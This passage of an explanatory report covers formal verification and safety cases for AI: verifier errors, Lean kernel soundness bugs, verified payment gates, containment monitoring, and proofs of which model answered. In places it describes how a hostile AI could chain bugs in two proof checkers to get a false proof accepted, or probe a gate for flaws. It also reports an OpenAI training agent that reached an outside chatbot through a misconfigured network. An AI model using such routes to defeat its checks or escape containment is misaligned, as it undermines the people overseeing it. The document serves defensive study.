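Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

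| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT problems translated into networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on altered images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
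| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT problems translated into networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate made the most mistakes, but it was an early version, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Many of the properties it called false really were false, but the counterexamples it gave were invalid. SobolBox's mistakes are unsurprising because it sometimes reports a proof based on samples, and its developer calls those results unsound.

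The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer against 3,164 correct ones. This is a good record, but the count may miss errors. When the organisers don't know the right answer, they can recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, a team using the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set involving vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

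Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore created problems whose answers they already knew. For each one, they chose an input close to an ordinary example and trained the network with two opposing goals. The network had to resist attacks everywhere nearby except at the chosen input, where it had to give a wrong answer, but only by a small margin, since a large one would be easier to detect. The researchers then discarded every problem in which a stronger attack found a counterexample.

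The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false. Kaulen and colleagues report that all the problems in the 2025 competition's version had counterexamples, so that version lacked this safeguard.

The 2026 version had 60 problems. Several tools proved 14 of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45. The standard attack in SuperSimple found none, although across the main track it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner. A network with a deliberately hidden failure can therefore look robust under a standard attack.

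### Making verifiers show their work

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. To make its proofs equally easy to check, a verifier can write out each one for a small proof checker. The two-ReLU network from earlier shows what such a proof contains:

> f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

Branch and bound proved that f never exceeds 2 by dividing the problem into three cases. When x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the bound is f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. The written proof records the two multipliers that finish this case, both ½. Half of x₁ ≤ 1 plus half of −x₂ ≤ 1 gives (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1, so f is at most 2. The checker repeats this arithmetic in exact fractions for every case and confirms that the cases cover all inputs.

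Proofs get larger and slower to check as the number of cases grows. If each case needs one multiplier per ReLU, a search with a million cases on a network of 300 ReLUs produces 300 million numbers to store and check. Exact fractions are also much slower than the rounded arithmetic that lets graphics processors bound thousands of cases at once. If the verifier found its multipliers with rounded arithmetic, the exact sum may fall just short of the bound, in which case the verifier has to repair the proof before the checker will accept it.

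Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind work only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring written proofs from every competitor as a long-term goal. This would catch false proofs even when no other tool finds a counterexample. It would not address the difference between exact arithmetic and the chip's rounded arithmetic, since the checker also uses exact arithmetic unless the statement being proved includes rounding.

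### Flaws in Lean

Proof checkers have bugs, and AI has become good at finding them. If a bug lets a checker accept one false statement, that statement can be used to prove any other. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers a and b are equal.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a fault in its kernel, the core that checks proofs (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had found the fault with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement as proved, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to subvert the check. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be fraudulent.

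A more serious fault emerged within days. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof relied on a gap in how the kernel checked certain complicated data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

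This time comparator was vulnerable as well. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Lean (2026) reports that Kumar built a proof that exploited both Lean's bug and an unrelated nanoda bug that developers had only recently fixed. The next major version, Lean 4.33.0, included several soundness fixes, and according to its notes, some of the bugs could get past comparator unless users also ran an external checker.

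Other faults lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was later patched.

In April 2026, kirancodes.me (2026) reported that fuzzing a verified library for ZIP archives had exposed an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. The header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its data as the largest number that 64 bits can hold. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the sum wrapped round, as in the binary search bug, and it reserved 23 bytes. Fuzzing also showed that the library used the stated size without checking it, which let an attacker crash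 the program. The article, as quoted in bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), concludes that both bugs lay outside the proofs, one in the trusted runtime and the other in a part with no specification.

An independent checker gives strong protection against accidents, because two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same mistake. It gives less protection against a capable AI that is trying to get a false proof accepted, because the AI can look for one bug in each checker and combine them, as Kumar did.

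Several precautions make the attack harder. Users can check an exported copy of the proof in a separate process, so that the AI's code never runs in the same process as the kernel. They can use checkers written by different teams, and have their own AI models search for bugs first. They can also keep every proof and recheck it after each fix. A false proof that relied on the old bug will then fail, though someone may already have acted on it.

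### How these doubts compare with doubt about the specification

For an honest proof in a widely used system, the axioms and the checker deserve the least doubt. seL4's developers similarly advise anyone worried about their proof to focus instead on its assumptions about hardware and unverified code. Bugs found in verified software support this advice, as 11 of the 16 that Fonseca and colleagues found were in interface code.

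Specifications seem to be a weaker point than verification software. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer in 3,165, while the audit of the CLEVER benchmark found faults in 80 of 161 specifications written by people. These figures measure different things, and the first may miss some errors, but the difference is very large. Fixing a kernel also helps the thousands of proofs that rely on it, whereas each new task needs its own specification.

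The checker is harder to trust when the AI is hostile, especially if one successful attack could do serious damage. But the AI has no need to attack the checker if the specification already permits what it wants. Kumar's 2019 presentation gives the example of a verified "box" for an AI that answers questions. The AI receives the product of two primes and has to find them. About half the time, the box prints the answer and gives no reward. Otherwise it erases the answer and gives a reward if the answer is right, so the AI can't gain reward by influencing whoever reads the answer.

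The project proved that the box's machine code follows its specification. But the printed specification gives the reward whenever the two numbers in the answer multiply to the number in the question. For 15, the answer 1 and 15 would therefore get the same reward as the intended answer, 3 and 5. Even a perfect compiler, checker and processor would carry out this rule as written.

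## Combining proofs and tests in one safety judgement

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system has to weigh doubts about specifications and assumptions together with the test results. Suppose engineers have proved that a system has a certain property as long as assumptions A hold. If the system still does harm, either A was false or the harm was of a kind that can occur while the property holds. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Writing Pr for probability, this gives

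> Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(not A) + Pr(harm outside the property)

An AI agent that manages customers' bank accounts could pay someone the customer hasn't approved, or it could give bad advice. Engineers can build a gate that blocks unapproved payments and prove that it works, but the proof doesn't cover the advice. If testers ran, for example, a separate set of 10,000 trials for each problem and found no failures, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of each problem per use, at about 95% confidence.

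| Evidence | Unapproved payments | Bad advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean tests for each | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Proof with Pr(not A) = 0.00001, 10,000 clean tests for advice | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.00031 |
| The same, with Pr(not A) ten times lower | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.000301 |
| Proof with Pr(not A) = 0.00001, 20,000 clean tests for advice | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |

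The proof almost halves the limit on the total. Further work on the same property would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from bad advice. The company gains more by having the testers who were looking for unapproved payments test the advice instead, as in the last row.

This benefit applies only if the two harms need separate tests. If the same 10,000 trials could have revealed either harm, finding neither would already limit the total to 0.0003, and the proof would not lower that limit. Proof helps most against very rare failures and deliberate attacks, where tests are weak.

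### How likely is a false assumption?

A proof cannot give the probability that its own assumptions are false. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) develops Bev Littlewood's idea of estimating a closely related probability, that the software is imperfect. Software is "perfect" if it will never fail, however long people use it. Because perfect software never fails and imperfect software can at worst fail every time, the probability of failure is no greater than the probability that the software is imperfect. An assessor who is 99.9% sure that a program is perfect can therefore put its probability of failure at no more than 0.001.

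A proof gives the assessor a reason to be more confident that the software is perfect, but the probability they assign to this is still a judgement. It has to allow for wrong requirements as well as faulty code, since software that meets the wrong requirements isn't perfect. According to Rushby, wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

The same figure can also describe very different risks. Suppose the bank's list of approved recipients is out of date on one use in 100,000. Over a million uses, about ten will be unprotected, probably scattered among different customers. Suppose instead that the gate has a one in 100,000 chance of containing a flaw that, once published, would leave every copy open. The average is again ten unprotected uses in a million, but there will almost certainly be none, and if the flaw exists, there could be a million.

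Rushby distinguishes uncertainty in the world, such as the scattered errors in the list, from uncertainty about the world, such as the doubt over the flaw. The bound treats them alike. A bank or regulator may reasonably fear the flaw more, because it could affect every customer before anyone can react.

### When probabilities can be multiplied

If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and harm requires both to fail, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this is usually wrong, even when separate teams wrote the programs, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program independently fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 uses, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as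 often as multiplication suggests.

A second program can still help a great deal. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby report that these systems have apparently had no critical failures in vast operating experience. But it is hard to calculate how much the diversity contributes.

Multiplication does work if one component is so simple that it may be perfect. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Design faults can stop a shutdown only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect depends only on its design, so a hard case cannot change it. If the chance of imperfection were also one in 1,000, multiplying the two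 figures would give a limit of one in a million.

In practice nobody knows either figure exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about the two are rarely independent. For example, an assessor who learns that the main system's designers misunderstood the reactor should also become less confident in the backup if its designers relied on the same description of the reactor. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to this difficulty.

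A verified gate around an AI agent resembles the reactor's backup, except that the agent might search the gate for flaws. If it found one, it might attempt forbidden payments because they would succeed. Its rate of attempts would then depend on whether the gate had a flaw, so multiplying a rate measured beforehand by the chance of a flaw would understate the risk.

### Dividing the work

The two terms of the bound need different methods. Proof suits properties that people can state exactly and that rarely change, because engineers have to redo or repair a proof when the code changes. The ban on unapproved payments qualifies, but "good advice" does not.

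Once a proof shows that the gate blocks payments to anyone not on the approved list, a red team gains little by repeating ordinary attempts to pay strangers. It should instead test the proof's assumptions, for instance by checking whether the agent can add a name to the list or whether another program also sends payments. It should also look for harmful actions that the specification permits, such as paying an approved electricity company the same bill fifty times.

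While the system runs, monitors check for signs that the assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the bank's own records include a payment that the gate never handled, the agent has found another way to make payments. Monitors also check for harms that the property doesn't cover, such as a sudden rise in complaints about advice.

OpenAI divides the work similarly when it contains models during training, but it relies on layers of isolation rather than a proof of the whole arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment, and monitors watch everything its frontier models produce. In September 2026, monitoring caught an agent that had reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. Detection took less than 15 minutes, but staff did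 not stop the job until two and a half hours later, and an alarm limits the damage from a false assumption only if someone can act on it quickly.

Tests and proofs can also reveal errors in each other. If a test shows a violation of a property that engineers have proved, an assumption is false, the checker has a bug, or the test is wrong. A long run of passed tests may mean only that the test generator never produces the inputs that cause failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out such explanations. A proof can provide that evidence for the property it covers.

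### Shared errors and outdated certificates

This division of labour fails if all the evidence comes from the same misunderstanding. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for software that limits a drug to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight *per day*, and the AI takes this as a limit on each dose. The AI's specification forbids any single dose above 10 milligrams per kilogram, its code enforces that rule, and its tests try one dose at a time. The proof is valid and every test passes, but a patient who receives four doses a day could get four times the daily maximum.

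If the AI misreads such requests 1% of the time and carries each mistake through all its work, the code, specification and tests will all be wrong 1% of the time. If three authors wrote them separately and each independently made the same mistake 1% of the time, all three would be wrong only once in a million requests. Real authors wouldn't be that independent, since ambiguous requests are hard for everyone. Even so, a pharmacist who wrote one test covering a whole day's doses would expose this error.

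Certificates can also become outdated. A proof about a neural network applies only to particular weights, which engineers can identify by a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. If an update changes the weights, the hash no longer matches and the proof doesn't cover the new network.

Engineers can sometimes extend the old proof to the updated network. Suppose they proved that the right answer's score leads by at least 0.01 throughout a region of inputs. If the update changes every score there by at most 0.004, the lead is still at least 0.002. But they have to prove the 0.004 limit, which means comparing the two networks on every input in the region.

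The proof about the bank's gate is still valid after the model is updated, but its assumptions may no longer be true, for example if the new version comes with a tool that can send payments directly. The earlier tests, which found no bad advice, no longer apply because they measured the old version.

### How a safety case holds the evidence

A safety case can bring all this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making have long used these structured arguments. A safety case for the bank's agent would begin with the claim that one particular version is safe enough to manage accounts for, say, six months. Three narrower claims could support it:

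| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only approved recipients | A proof about the gate | Another route for payments, or errors in the approved list |
| It gives bad advice on at most 3 uses in 10,000 | 10,000 answers in which reviewers found no fault | Different questions next month, or faults the reviewers missed |
| Other serious harm is unlikely | A failed red-team search, with the share of planted faults it found | A kind of harm that nobody looked for |

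The last column matters most because each entry needs its own evidence. Small differences in wording also matter. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) examines a case based on statistical tests of the kind used in some nuclear applications, and replaces the claim "Passed N tests" with the claim that N successive demands produced no failures *and that there were no other failures*. A company that ran 12,000 tests and reported only the last 10,000 could truthfully make the original claim even if some of the first 2,000 had failed.

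Researchers have also tried to calculate the strength of the whole argument. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, each verification method returns a lower bound on the probability that a claim holds and a confidence level for that bound. The framework combines these results, assuming that all the evidence is independent.

The independence assumption makes little difference for claims that must all be true. If two limits each have 99% confidence, the chance that both are right is 98.01% with independence and at least 98% without it. The assumption matters far more when two pieces of evidence support the *same* claim. For example, a second AI judge with the same blind spot as the first may add almost no evidence.

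### What aviation can lend to AI

Aviation has decades of experience in fitting software into such arguments. Its best-known target is a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour for each possible catastrophic failure. Rushby derives this from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. He assumes that the aircraft have a hundred possible catastrophic failures and that the designers expect none of them to occur in that time. Random testing can measure software failure rates only down to about one in 10,000, which is far above this target.

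Regulators therefore look at how developers built and checked the software. DO-178B, the guidelines in use when Rushby wrote, set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The tolerated probability of a major failure is about 10,000 times that of a catastrophic one. Rushby argues that the nine extra objectives can justify this difference because they raise the probability that the software is perfect. This explains the practice, but somebody must still judge how much each objective contributes.

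DO-178B mainly checks that software correctly implements its requirements. This fits machine learning badly, since nobody can write complete requirements for a task such as recognising pedestrians.

Aircraft already use an arrangement that may transfer better to AI. A complex program does the work while a much simpler one monitors it for unsafe behaviour and triggers a recovery. Rushby cites aviation guidelines under which this can be acceptable where failure would be catastrophic, provided the complex program is built to the standard for major failures and the monitor to the highest standard. For machine learning, this would mean leaving the network largely unverified and concentrating proof on the monitor. It works only if a simple program can detect danger and a safe recovery exists. Both conditions are easier to meet for an aircraft leaving its permitted altitude than for a chatbot giving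 medical advice.

### OpenAI's first safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

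The guidelines let several people challenge a case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. That rule suits false assumptions that affect every use at once.

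OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After release, it depends more on the model's alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. A safety review examines both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞. The company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

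In a safety case built on these stages, proof could contribute most during research, where the claims concern network connections and file permissions. The later stages depend increasingly on the claim that a released model behaves as its developers intend, which proof could do less to support. The reviews are also internal, and the people who can veto a run work for a company that wants to finish it.

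### Certificates that a regulator could require

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. A regulator who wanted safety cases to include certificates would have to decide which properties the certificates should cover, who should check them and how to tie each one to a particular model.

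For AI outputs that must follow exact rules, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that a named authority publish each rule in machine-checkable form. The AI would return each answer with a proof that it follows the rule. Before anyone acted on the answer, the user would record a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time in an unalterable ledger. An auditor could later establish exactly what the user had checked.

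Examples include tax calculations and the behaviour of self-driving cars. The method doesn't cover free-form prose, and it doesn't show that the rule is right or that the input is genuine. A tax return based on forged receipts could therefore come with a valid proof. A regulator could sensibly require certificates for calculations, access controls and limits on an agent's actions, but not a certificate that a chatbot is harmless.

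Anyone with a proof checker can check the proof, so this part requires little trust in the company. Checking the assumptions is harder, because an assessor has to see how the system is set up. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are beginning to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors get access that other outsiders lack, but the company being assessed grants it voluntarily.

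Legislation could make such checks less dependent on a company's goodwill. OpenAI has announced support for two relevant Californian bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Those standards would need to require auditors reviewing a certificate to test its assumptions as well as rerun the proof checker.

### Proving which model answered

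A certificate about one model is worthless to a customer if the company secretly uses another. Cryptography offers a way to detect the switch. In Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, the check works roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on an input and produces a proof for each layer that the layer's output follows from its input and the published weights.
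3. Further hashes link the layers, so the company can't replace an intermediate result.
4. An auditor checks the proofs without seeing the weights.

This is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The company still sees the customer's question.

The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for a model with 12 layers, but producing them is slow. The largest complete layer that Wang measured was a sixth as wide as the layers in the smallest GPT-2, and its proof took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the whole of that GPT-2, Wang projects about 14 minutes on a graphics processor, or two minutes with 12 of them. That delay might be acceptable for a medical or legal decision but is far too slow for conversation, and today's frontier models are much larger.

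A regulator could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a sample of answers. The company would first have to commit to each answer, so it couldn't change the record after learning which answers the regulator had chosen. If the company had used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time.

A proof of which model produced an answer does not show that the answer is safe. If the named model recommends a dangerous dose, the proof confirms only that the recommendation came from that model. Wang explicitly excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data. In the combined bound, this kind of proof lowers the probability that the model in use differs from the one the certificate describes. It does not reduce the risk of harm outside the certified property.

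### European rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act relies on "human oversight" as a safeguard. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that the Act assumes oversight will be effective without clearly defining what it requires. As of November 2025, the accompanying code of practice didn't define it either, which left the task to standards bodies such as ISO and the European CEN and CENELEC. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell", for example by approving every decision without being able to judge it.

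The Act also applies to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models with "systemic risk" under the Act and frontier models under a Californian law. It includes models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where a model might get around oversight.

Manheim and Homewood propose separating control, which prevents failures before or during use, from oversight, which reviews what happened or governs the system from outside. By their definitions, the bank's gate is control, and a red-team exercise before release is oversight. Control without continuous human judgement requires a formal statement of the limits and when they apply, much as a certificate does. Oversight requires people who understand the system well enough to notice when it fails.

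For a gate, a standard based on this distinction could require the company to supply the certificate, the results of attacks on its assumptions, and the hash of the gate's code. For a human reviewer, the company would report how many planted errors the reviewer caught and how much time the reviewer had for each decision.
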